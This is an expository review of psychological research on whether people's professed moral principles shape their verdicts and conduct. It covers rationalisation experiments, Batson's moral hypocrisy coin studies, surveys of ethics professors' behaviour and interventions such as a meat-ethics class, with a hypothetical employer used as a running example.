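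In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people on a bus. For half of the students, the victim was "Tyrone Payton" and the people on the bus belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was "Chip Ellsworth III" and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then rated the act and several general statements, such as the claim that we should never violate core principles even if the net result is better. Liberal students gave more consequentialist answers when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone. Students who were more conservative answered much the same in both versions.

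A second experiment, with 176 people, produced the same pattern by changing only the name of an injured man who might be thrown off a sinking lifeboat. The researchers asked some of these people whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no.

Conservatives showed a bias of their own in a study of 144 students about the Iraq War. They were more willing to accept an attack that killed innocent civilians when Americans killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Finally, the researchers tried to create a bias by having 92 students unscramble sentences that contained either patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal" or words such as "diversity" and "minority". Students who saw the patriotic words were more willing to accept the deaths of Iraqi civilians, scoring 4.17 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.59 for the others.

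Another experiment complicates the idea that such principles are mere rationalisations. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other, and the students answered them almost identically. Liberals who first refused to sacrifice Tyrone then refused to sacrifice Chip, although other liberals were readier to accept Chip's death when they read about him first. The students seem to have adopted a principle that suited the first case and then applied it to the second, where it no longer favoured the side they preferred. They may only have wanted to look consistent, but a principle that began as a rationalisation still affected their next verdict.

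These results are only suggestive. The researchers averaged people's verdicts on the case with their answers to the general statements, so we cannot tell how much their views on the general principle shifted. Four of the five main results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The analysis of the 38 students also appears to count each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence, which makes the effect of order look more certain than it was. Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing the results of many experiments in which a few words are supposed to change people's later judgments.

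In a 2005 study, Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had found a similar flexibility in hiring. People who had to choose a police chief decided that the job required whatever credentials the male applicant had. The bias disappeared if they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex. Inge could guard against the same bias by writing down what the job requires before she reads any applications.

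### Defending the opposite view

If people can find reasons for any verdict they like, they may also find reasons for a verdict they only think is theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a magic trick. They asked 160 volunteers how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, some about general principles and others about current controversies. As the volunteers turned the pages, glue on the back of the clipboard secretly removed a slip of paper and exposed two statements with the opposite meaning, while the volunteers' ratings stayed in place. A volunteer who had agreed that an act may be permissible even if it might harm the innocent would now seem to have agreed that such an act is not permissible.

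The researchers then asked the volunteers to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. The volunteers did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites other experiments that found the same kind of failure with choices between faces, consumer products and political positions.

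Some volunteers may have overlooked a small change of wording, or assumed that they had misread the statement the first time and trusted the answer they had marked. Neither mistake would mean that they had no moral attitudes. A person who barely agrees with a statement can also defend its opposite without changing their view much. The results count more strongly against the assumption that someone who argues well for a principle must hold it. Inge's fluent defence of open competition shows that she understands the principle, and perhaps that she remembers saying she supports it.

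This experiment gives Ross little support. If attitudes drive action, people should have noticed that they were defending something they disapproved of. Like Wicker's review, the experiment suggests that some professed attitudes are as unstable as professed principles.

Reasons people invent afterwards can also change their later opinions. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers on political issues and asked some of them to argue for the altered answers. People's opinions moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

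### Philosophers and the order of cases

Philosophers should do better, since they think about principles for a living, and Haidt himself listed them among the few groups that reason well. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They asked professional philosophers and other people about pairs of cases, including two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

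Many philosophers explain the difference between these cases with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The man on the bridge is a means, because his body stops the trolley, while the person on the side track is not. But people who read about the push first tended to judge the diversion more harshly, and so more like the push. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everybody else's. Philosophers who had read about the push first were also less likely to endorse the doctrine afterward.

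In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of a similar size even among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion. Encouraging participants to pause and consider other versions of a case did not reduce the effects.

Letting verdicts shape principles can be reasonable. Many philosophers deliberately test a principle against cases and revise it when it gives the wrong answer. McHugh's participants did something similar when they judged activities that might harm those who take part. They were more lenient if they had just answered questions about boxing and team sports, presumably because these reminded them of acceptable risks. Such a reminder is a sensible reason to revise a general view, but the order in which a questionnaire presents two trolley cases is no reason to accept or reject the doctrine of double effect.

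Philosophers' moral theories tend to match their verdicts about particular cases. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a survey of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, in which consequentialists were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several. Their theory may guide their verdicts, or philosophers who were already willing to make that sacrifice may have become consequentialists because the theory fit their view.

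### Rules people follow but cannot state

So far, people have stated principles that may have done little to produce their verdicts. A rule can also guide verdicts although the person who follows it has never put it into words. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser looked for such rules in a 2006 study. They gave people many pairs of cases that differed in one respect, and then asked those who had judged a pair differently to explain why. They tested three possible rules:

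- Harming someone by doing something is worse than harming them by failing to act.
- Harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.
- Harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

All three principles affected people's verdicts. Most people could state the rule about acting and failing to act, and a smaller majority could state the rule about physical contact. Only about a third could explain why they had judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect. The others had applied the doctrine of double effect without knowing it. Some people recognised that physical contact had influenced them but were unwilling to defend it as morally relevant, so people may also reject a rule they follow once they notice it.

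Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite such findings as a main reason to think that moral judgment is often intuitive. But an intuitive verdict can still follow a principle. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. Someone who cannot explain a moral verdict may likewise be following a rule they cannot state, so dumbfounding alone does not show that principles have no influence.

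Asking people for their principles can therefore mislead an observer in two ways. Inge may say that she hires on merit when merit makes no difference to whom she hires. She may also favour applicants who talk like her family without noticing it, so that she would be sincere if she denied it. An observer could discover both facts by varying one feature of the applications at a time, but not by listening to her reasons.

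### When arguments change verdicts

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested directly whether reasoning can change a verdict. In one experiment, some participants read a strong argument for tolerating what the siblings Julie and Mark did, namely that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so is no guide when contraception makes these impossible. Others read a weak argument, that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument made people more tolerant than the weak one did, but only if they had to wait two minutes before answering. If an argument merely stirred up a new feeling, it is not obvious why its quality should have mattered only when people had time to think.

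In the other experiment, people either solved three puzzles before judging moral dilemmas or judged the dilemmas first. Each puzzle had an obvious but wrong answer, which was meant to teach people to distrust their first thoughts. Those who did the puzzles first were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This result has not replicated reliably. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* reports that Paxton and colleagues obtained it again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but that Attie and Knobe found no significant difference in 2017. In the original experiment, people who solved more puzzles before the dilemmas gave more consequentialist answers (a correlation of 0.39). A further replication found a correlation of only 0.14, which could be due to chance. The Julie and Mark experiment tests something different, but it would be unwise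 to rely on it heavily.

*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) gives further evidence that principles affect verdicts. It found that people who agreed more strongly with rules against doing harm judged dilemmas differently from those who agreed less. Their view of such rules affected whether they approved of damaging a resource to prevent greater damage when they considered that decision on its own. But when they compared it directly with letting the greater damage happen, which made plain how much harm following the rules would allow, they judged by the total harm.

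Rivero and Stone (2023), in *The American public's attitudes over how judges use legal principles*, asked more than 2,300 Americans which principles judges should use to decide cases. People across the political spectrum wanted judges to respect precedent, but liberals were considerably more willing than conservatives to let judges consider matters such as public opinion. In an experiment, people supported a Supreme Court decision more if they approved of the principles the judges had used to justify it, and less if they disliked them.

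Rivero and Stone concentrated on little-known cases, in which few people would have felt strongly about who should win. Haidt would expect reasons to have the most influence in such cases. Politics also influenced which principles people favoured, especially among those who knew more about the Court. A principle can therefore change someone's view of a ruling even if they adopted that principle because their party did.

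The philosopher Joshua May gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt does. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), he argues that much moral reasoning is fast and unconscious, so a verdict that arrives suddenly may still result from an inference. People's verdicts respond to what someone intended and what harm they caused, both of which a reasonable judge would consider. May also doubts that experiments have shown moral judgment to be generally irrational. In his view, the influences they uncover are rarely both strong and morally irrelevant.

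The patriotic words in Uhlmann's experiment fit this pattern fairly well, since they shifted answers by little more than half a point on a seven-point scale. But a weak influence can decide a close case. If the stranger is only slightly better qualified than the nephew, a small bias towards family is enough to change whom Inge hires.

In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine adds that reasoning can shape intuitions long before they are needed. People who have thought about a principle and practised applying it may come to judge by it automatically. Suppose Inge has spent 20 years making herself read applications without looking at the names. She may now feel uneasy the moment her nephew applies, before she has thought of a reason. Her verdict would come before her explanation, as Haidt describes, but her principle would have produced it.

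## Do people act on their principles when it costs them?

Inge's principle may make her uneasy about her nephew's application, but acting on it means hiring the stranger, and she will have to give something up to do that. The social psychologist Daniel Batson studied whether people act on their principles in such cases by giving them a small, private choice between fairness and their own interest. He came to think that most of them showed "moral hypocrisy", meaning that they wanted to appear moral but avoid the sacrifice of being moral if they could.

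### The coin in the plastic wrapper

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. Each participant had to take one of two tasks and give the other to a person she would never meet, who would not know that anybody had made a choice. She made the choice alone, behind a closed door. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was dull and earned nothing.

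When the experimenters said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 participants kept the good task for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant that the choice was morally right, they rated their choice only 4.4 on average. Those who gave the good task away rated theirs 8.4.

In another version, the experimenters added that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and they left a coin for anyone who wanted to use it. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten kept the good task, when a fair coin would have given it to about five. Chance alone would produce a result that favourable to the flippers only about once in a hundred such experiments, so some participants almost certainly went against the result of their toss.

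Of those who did not flip the coin, 90% also kept the good task, so flipping did not help the other person. But it affected how participants saw themselves. Those who flipped and kept the good task rated their choice 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who kept it without flipping. Inge would be doing much the same if she advertised the job, interviewed the stranger, hired her nephew as she had always planned, and thought herself fairer than a competitor who appointed his niece without advertising.

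*Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) found no support for the possibility that flippers who won honestly had raised the group's average because their consciences were clear. The researchers secretly watched the flips through a tiny opening in a covered window. Participants who flipped and then cheated rated their choice 5.56, while those who took the good task without flipping rated theirs 3.89.

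### What the mirror changed

In case participants had confused themselves about which side of the coin meant what, Batson's team labelled the sides for *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999). People who flipped the coin still kept the good task more often than chance would predict. The team then hung a mirror in the room, because earlier research had found that people cheat less when they are made more aware of themselves. With the mirror there, those who flipped the coin kept the good task no more often than chance would predict. Among those who did not flip, the share who kept it fell to 62%.

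The mirror did not make the good task less attractive, so the reward alone cannot explain why participants usually cheated. Batson thought that people normally avoid comparing their behavior with their standards, and that a mirror makes the comparison harder to avoid. Forgetfulness seems a poorer explanation, since Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that people falsified the coin flip because social standards were not prominent in their minds.

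The mirror helped only when the experimenters had mentioned fairness beforehand. Otherwise, participants facing the mirror tended to adjust their standards to suit their conduct. Four said the most moral choice was to take the good task oneself, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Only three favoured a random method, and three favoured giving the good task away. Thinking about oneself can apparently help a person follow a principle or find a more convenient one, but these groups are too small to show how common either response is.

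### Hypocrisy or too high a price?

Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, contrast moral hypocrisy with "overpowered integrity", in which people intend to be moral but drop the intention once they see what they would have to sacrifice. Both can lead to the same act. If Inge advertises the job and then gives it to her nephew, she may never have meant to consider anyone else, or she may have meant to consider everyone until her sister telephoned in tears.

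Raising the stakes should help to distinguish people who intend to be fair from those who only want to look fair. In a version with higher stakes, poor performance could lead to electric shocks. Only 30% of participants then flipped the coin, and all participants kept the better task, whether or not they had flipped. Someone who is pretending has no reason to avoid the coin, since she will ignore an unfavourable result anyway, but someone who would feel bound by the result has a strong reason not to flip it. The fall from 50% to 30% therefore suggests that some people intend to be fair when the stakes are low. However, a pretender may think that fear of shocks is enough of an excuse without the coin, and in groups this small the fall could be due to chance. Batson and Thompson concluded that both motives occur.

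A better test is to offer people a coin toss they cannot overrule. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies of 256 people who played a "dictator game", in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. People were willing to let a seemingly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Overpowered integrity does not explain this well, because they turned down a binding toss before they had lost one. They seem to have foreseen that they might want to cheat, and the paper's conclusion is that hypocrites do not deceive themselves.

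This extends Batson's finding to more people and a different game, but conflicts with his view that hypocrites deceive themselves. The study also linked hypocrisy to valuing conformity, which suggests that hypocrites care about other people's opinions. Batson's participants showed that they cared too. When the experimenters said the other person would learn how the participant had assigned the tasks, 80% used the coin, but they kept the good task as often as before.

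### Why cheat in an empty room?

In most versions of Batson's experiment, though, participants believed nobody would learn how they had chosen. May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, thinks this counts against Batson's cynicism. People who cared only about their reputation could have skipped the coin flip. Fiddling with the flip in private makes sense for someone who wants to justify her choice to herself, and May argues that only a person who cares about being moral would want to do so.

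Batson could reply that participants merely wanted to avoid feeling guilty, which is a selfish aim. May answers that people feel guilty about breaking a standard only if they already care about it. Someone who did not care might fear punishment but would not feel guilty. He concludes that the participants probably acted from both self-interest and a real wish to live up to their principles.

May makes a good case that these people cared at least somewhat about morality. But their concern did little for the other participant, who nearly always got the dull task. Wanting to feel justified is different from wanting a stranger to have a fair chance, because a good enough excuse will satisfy the first wish.

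Sie doubts that the participants had accepted the principle of equal chances. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries and both see an expensive-looking bracelet. They have equal claims to it, and it would be awkward for one of them to grab it. If one person arrives earlier and sees the bracelet alone, it would be kind of her to share her luck with the next helper, but she has no duty to. A participant whom the experimenters let assign the tasks may reasonably feel that she is like the helper who arrived first. When she rates her choice as not very moral, she may mean only that she could have been nicer.

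On this view, the experimenters created much of the hypocrisy by presenting a principle as the moral one. People then professed a rule that they did not live by and perhaps did not need to. This objection would not help Inge, who has professed equal opportunity for years without prompting from an experimenter.

### Professors of ethics

Batson's students had a few minutes to consider a principle that someone else had suggested. Professional ethicists spend their careers on moral questions, so one might expect them to act on their principles more reliably. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

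Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors at universities in five American states in 2009, and 58% responded. The professors first rated various acts from very bad to very good and then answered questions about their own conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust also measured some of this conduct directly by checking state voting records and sending professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, for example about office hours. They promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, to see whether this raised the response rate. The figures below come from the study's 2011 manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

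| View or conduct | Type of evidence | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | Stated view | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at last evening meal | Self-report | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Giving 10% of income to charity is good | Stated view | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given, among donors | Self-report | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
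| Rise in response rate with the charity offer | Direct measure | 0 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Regularly voting is good | Stated view | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year | Direct measure | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Not consistently answering student emails is bad | Stated view | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Answers at least 95% of student emails | Self-report | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| Replies to three test emails | Direct measure | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

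In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust, ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten the evening before could be due to chance. Some ethicists seem to live by their view, since 27% reported eating no mammal meat, compared with 13% of professors outside philosophy. The largest gap in opinion appeared when Schwitzgebel and Rust also divided people by age and sex. Among female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% condemned eating meat, compared with 7% of male non-philosophers born before 1960. Yet 38% of those women had eaten it at their last evening meal, as had 37% of everyone else in the survey.

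Ethicists also said that professors should give more than they themselves reported giving. Among respondents who thought a typical professor should give something, ethicists proposed 5.9% of income and the other two groups proposed 4.8%. The $10 charity offer made no difference to ethicists' response rate, but the sum is small, and few professors in any group seemed to care much about it.

A study that sent professors three test emails shows why it matters to measure conduct directly. Professors who more strongly condemned ignoring student emails tended to claim a higher reply rate, especially if they were ethicists. But those who called it bad answered 63% of the test emails, compared with 61% for those who did not. Of 122 professors who received all three emails and said they answered every student email, only 31% replied to all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student"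 to mean a student whose name they recognised. Three emails are also a small sample of anyone's conduct, and combining many acts might have revealed a stronger connection between professors' views and their conduct.

Other answers were unreliable too. About four in ten philosophers not on the American Philosophical Association's membership list said they were members. Schwitzgebel and Rust counted each philosopher's suspicious answers, some of which may have been honest mistakes. Philosophers with two or more suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys slightly more strongly than the rest.

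The correlation between how good professors thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. Reflection does not seem to have made ethicists more principled, though, since they did not vote more often than the others and their voting rates were no more spread out. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest instead that professors vote, or don't, for reasons unrelated to philosophy, and that ethicists are better at bringing their opinions into line with their habits. On charity, ethicists' views about how much to give matched their reported donations least closely of the three groups. Across all the measures, ethicists were about as consistent as everyone else.

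Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning does much to change conduct. The results do not show that reasoning has no effect. People with weak moral feelings may go into ethics and reason their way up to average behavior, or ethicists may rarely apply their professional thinking to everyday matters such as answering email. A university lesson on the ethics of eating meat did lead students to buy less meat.

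Schwitzgebel and Rust had led all the published quantitative research on ethicists' behavior when they wrote *The Behavior of Ethicists*, so a survey by other researchers was especially useful. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schönegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated and extended their study in German-speaking countries. On some issues, ethicists and other philosophers there held more lenient views than other professors. Vegetarianism was the only issue on which ethicists both held stricter views and reported better conduct.

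### People who care about being moral

Professors may be unusual. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies to test whether people in general behave better if they have a stronger "moral identity", which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In the most common questionnaire, people rate how strongly they want to have nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest.

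Hertz and Krettenauer found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral conduct, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.25, though results differed considerably between studies. Someone in the upper half on moral identity has roughly a 57% chance of being in the upper half on conduct, and moral identity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in conduct. A correlation of this size is typical in social psychology, and they found no reason to prefer moral identity to moral judgment or moral emotions as a predictor.

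Flattering self-reports explain only a little of the correlation. It was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-reports and 0.21 where researchers or acquaintances reported the conduct. It fell to 0.17 when researchers observed the conduct themselves, but they usually observe one narrow situation, whereas acquaintances can draw on months or years of someone's behaviour.

Hertz and Krettenauer use their result to question Batson's cynicism, asking why people who say morality matters to them would behave better if everyone only wanted to appear moral. This is a fair objection to the claim that such statements are always empty. But a person who wants a good reputation may also give high ratings on the questionnaire and behave well where others will notice. Conduct may also shape identity, as when someone who volunteers at a shelter comes to think of herself as caring. Experiments that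 remind people of their moral identity could show whether it affects what they do, but the studies that used such reminders or implicit tests found an average correlation of only 0.11.

Moral identity is also broader than any one principle. Inge could answer the questionnaire honestly and score high by thinking of how generous she is to her nephew.

### Four explanations for falling short

*What's Wrong with Morality?* (Batson, 2011) attributes moral people's bad behavior to weak moral motivation, whereas psychologists usually blame poor judgment or pressure from the situation. Weak motivation would explain why fewer participants flipped the coin when they might receive shocks, and why some ethicists eat what they think they should not. It explains the mirror's effect less well. Participants got no reward for being fair in front of the mirror, so those who flipped the coin fairly there must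 already have had enough motivation to do so, unless the mirror made them feel watched.

People may also excuse in themselves what they would condemn in others. The students who kept the good task without flipping a coin did not do this, since they rated their own choice well below the middle of the scale. Those who flipped and then cheated were more lenient with themselves, so the appearance of a fair procedure may have helped them excuse the result. Testing this properly would require people to judge the same act when they do it themselves and when someone else does it.

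Valdesolo and DeSteno reported a related double standard in 2007, in which people forgave an unfair act more readily if a member of their own group had committed it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue"* (2024) repeated the study online with 610 Americans and adapted it to political parties with another 606. These experiments did not reproduce the original findings, but they did find some favouritism towards people's own group when the groups were arbitrary, and harsher treatment of opponents when the groups were political. The evidence for this kind of double standard is mixed, and it does not bear directly on Batson's coin.

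Another possibility is that people aim only to be about as good as their peers. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong still has lunch with colleagues who eat it, and may feel she is doing well enough if she eats no more than they do. This would explain why the groups differ so much in their views and so little in what they eat. But only 27% of the professors who condemned eating meat had eaten it the evening before, compared with 47% of the others. The peer explanation does not by itself account for this difference, because colleagues in the same department have similar peers. However, vegetarians may choose vegetarian friends, and people who love meat may avoid condemning it.

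In Batson's experiments, participants were told what others had thought fairest but not what others had done, so the experiments do not test the influence of peers' behavior. Experimenters could tell some participants that nearly everyone keeps the better task and tell others that most people give it to the other person. If people aim to match their peers, the two groups should behave differently but still agree about what is fair.

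Finally, the principle may never have influenced what people do. If so, people should behave the same whether or not they accept it, and making them compare their conduct with the principle should not bring the two closer. The email results fit this explanation, though so few professors approved of ignoring students that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The mirror result is evidence against it, at least for the students who used the coin. Inge could try something similar by rereading her statement on equal opportunity just before the interviews. If she then hires the stranger, her principle did have some influence on her, which she had been avoiding. But she might instead become convinced that the statement was never meant for family firms.

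## When professed principles begin to constrain conduct

Inge's statement on equal opportunity may have little effect on her partly because nobody has asked her to defend it. A principle that people merely repeat can start to affect what they do once they work out reasons for it, someone shows them that they have been breaking it, or they have to justify themselves in public.

### Values without reasons

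In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth often. People's confidence in a truism was surprisingly easy to shake with an argument against it, because they had never practised defending it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that moral and political values are truisms too. People do use values to argue for other positions. In an example from Maio (2002), *Values*, one person opposes abortion because it threatens the "sanctity of life" and another defends it because it promotes "freedom". But using freedom as a premise doesn't give people practice in explaining why freedom matters.

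Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values. Participants' ratings of the values changed afterwards, which should not have happened if they already had good reasons for them. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not given participants supporting arguments. People seem to have been working out their reasons for the first time and adjusting their ratings to match. They resemble Mill's idle believers, though people can care about a value without having many reasons for it, just as many parents would struggle to say why their children's happiness matters.

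Thinking about reasons also affected conduct. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated others more equally than people who had only been reminded of equality. Both groups had equality in mind, so a reminder alone does not explain the difference.

A follow-up study suggests that the reasons may have worked by bringing examples to mind. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which people divided points between members of their own group and members of another, with the groups formed on a trivial basis. People divided the points more equally after considering a typical equality issue, such as sex discrimination, than after considering an unusual one, such as unfairness to left-handed people, or after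 only being reminded of the value. A familiar example may help people recognise that the principle covers the next case. If so, recalling a good applicant who lost a job to somebody's cousin would help Inge more than writing an essay on justice.

Participants in these experiments divided points among other people, so they gave up nothing by being fair. In an article for Green Alliance (2011), a British environmental organisation, Maio criticised campaigners who think the gap between values and action cannot be bridged. His experiments support him when acting on a value takes little sacrifice, but they don't show whether people would give up a car or disappoint a nephew for their values.

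### A class on eating meat

Until recently, there was little evidence that studying moral arguments changes what people do outside a laboratory. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw any conclusion.

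Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a controlled study with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small group. The article on meat was by the philosopher James Rachels, who starts from the principle, which hardly anybody disputes, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. He argues that factory farms cause great pain, that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for it, and that people should therefore stop buying factory-farmed meat.

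The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, a drop of about one meat purchase in seven. It stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. Perhaps most students in the meat group cut down slightly, or a few stopped eating meat on campus altogether. Students who had studied meat were also more likely to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical (43% compared with 29%). The researchers also gave students food vouchers, but too few students used them to show any effect.

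Scientific American reported that the psychologist Nina Strohminger was surprised one day in class could make such a difference and could not rule out an unknown cause. Schwitzgebel himself suspected that argument had mattered least. He thought that vegetarian classmates and teaching assistants had probably made vegetarianism look normal and achievable, and that the video had stirred students' feelings. Cokelet and Singer thought reasoning played a larger part. The disagreement matters to teachers and to developers who train AI models on the reasons behind a principle as well as the principle itself.

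The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested the effect of the video. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article, and showed half of them a video of factory farms. The video made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Meat again fell as a share of larger purchases, from 51% to 42%, while students outside these classes bought as much as before. Schwitzgebel may still be right about the influence of classmates and teaching assistants, since every student in the classes took part in a discussion. Separating that influence from the effect of the argument would require some students to read the article alone.

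These students formed a new judgment about a particular act, but may not have come to care more about animal pain in general. They had probably always thought it wrong to cause pain without good reason, and the class showed them that this principle applied to their lunch. Professional ethicists have already heard the argument many times, which might help explain why knowing it has so little visible effect on what they eat.

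### Freedom first, equality eleventh

In experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach had students rank 18 values, including freedom, equality and happiness. He then showed them how other students at the university had ranked the same values, rather than giving them arguments. On average, the others had put freedom first and equality eleventh. Rokeach told the participants that students in general apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who supported civil rights demonstrations ranked equality far higher than people who did not, and invited them to compare their own rankings. The control group only ranked the values.

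The session lasted less than an hour. When students ranked the values again, those who had seen the comparison moved equality up, and more than a year later they still ranked it higher than before. Three to five months after the session, and again about a year after that, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People sent all the students a letter that invited them to join for a dollar and did not mention the experiment. Most students in both groups ignored it, but more than twice as many replied from the group that had seen the comparison as from the control group.

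This is better evidence than Westie's interviews in Indianapolis, where people who noticed a conflict between two answers only had to change one of them. Rokeach's students had to supply a dollar and a stamp, months after anyone had spoken to them about equality. The result also fits Myrdal's theory that people who recognise a conflict among their valuations tend to settle it in favour of the more general one. However, a dollar is a small sum, and Rokeach had all but told the students which ranking a decent person would give.

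Rokeach thought that the students had become dissatisfied with themselves when they found that their values did not fit their self-image, and that his procedure should work with other values too. William Brown tested this in a dissertation at the same university. For one group, he replaced freedom with happiness, so that students saw how they ranked happiness and equality. Brown found that these students raised their ranking of equality over six weeks, much as Rokeach's had. But when he also removed civil rights from the argument, students did not differ from the control group on any measure. He concluded that mentioning civil rights had made students feel selfish, and that this feeling had changed them.

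If Brown was right, inconsistency alone does very little to move people. A student who learns that she ranks happiness above equality has no particular reason to object until she thinks of the people who go without. Someone who wants to move Inge should therefore spend less time on the contradiction in her opinions and more on the stranger who will be out of work because of it.

### Preaching and remembering

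Jeff Stone and colleagues (1994) wanted to get students to use condoms. Most students already favoured using them, but many did not. One group recorded a video speech urging teenagers to practise safe sex, a second recalled times they had failed to use a condom, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Afterwards, all the students could buy condoms cheaply with the money they had earned for taking part.

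| Share who bought condoms | Did not recall their own lapses | Recalled their own lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Did not record a speech | 44% | 50% |
| Recorded a speech | 33% | 83% |

Neither the speech nor the memories had much effect alone. This counts against the idea that the students had simply forgotten about condoms, because either one should have reminded them. Students who did both had told others to do something and then had to admit that they did not do it themselves. But each percentage is based on fewer than 20 students. Buying condoms is also not the same as using them, and the researchers had only students' own reports of use.

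Dickerson and colleagues (1992), in *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation*, ran a similar experiment on a campus during a drought. They cite an earlier study in which 94% of 500 people favoured picking up litter, but only 2% picked up the piece that an experimenter had left in their way. Their own participants were swimmers on their way to the showers. Those who both signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and answered questions about their own wasteful habits showered for about three and a half minutes, compared with about five for those who did neither. Here either step alone also cut showers to a little over four minutes, so hypocrisy explains only part of the saving.

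Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure affects both intentions and behavior. Including unpublished studies partly guards against journals' tendency to print only successes. It is less clear which parts of the procedure matter. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, were still investigating the role of the first step, in which people speak up for the principle, 30 years after the condom study. The underlying theory, that people change to escape the discomfort of inconsistency, also calls for caution. In 2024, a replication in 39 laboratories failed to reproduce the expected result of another classic experiment on such discomfort, in which people write essays against their own opinions.

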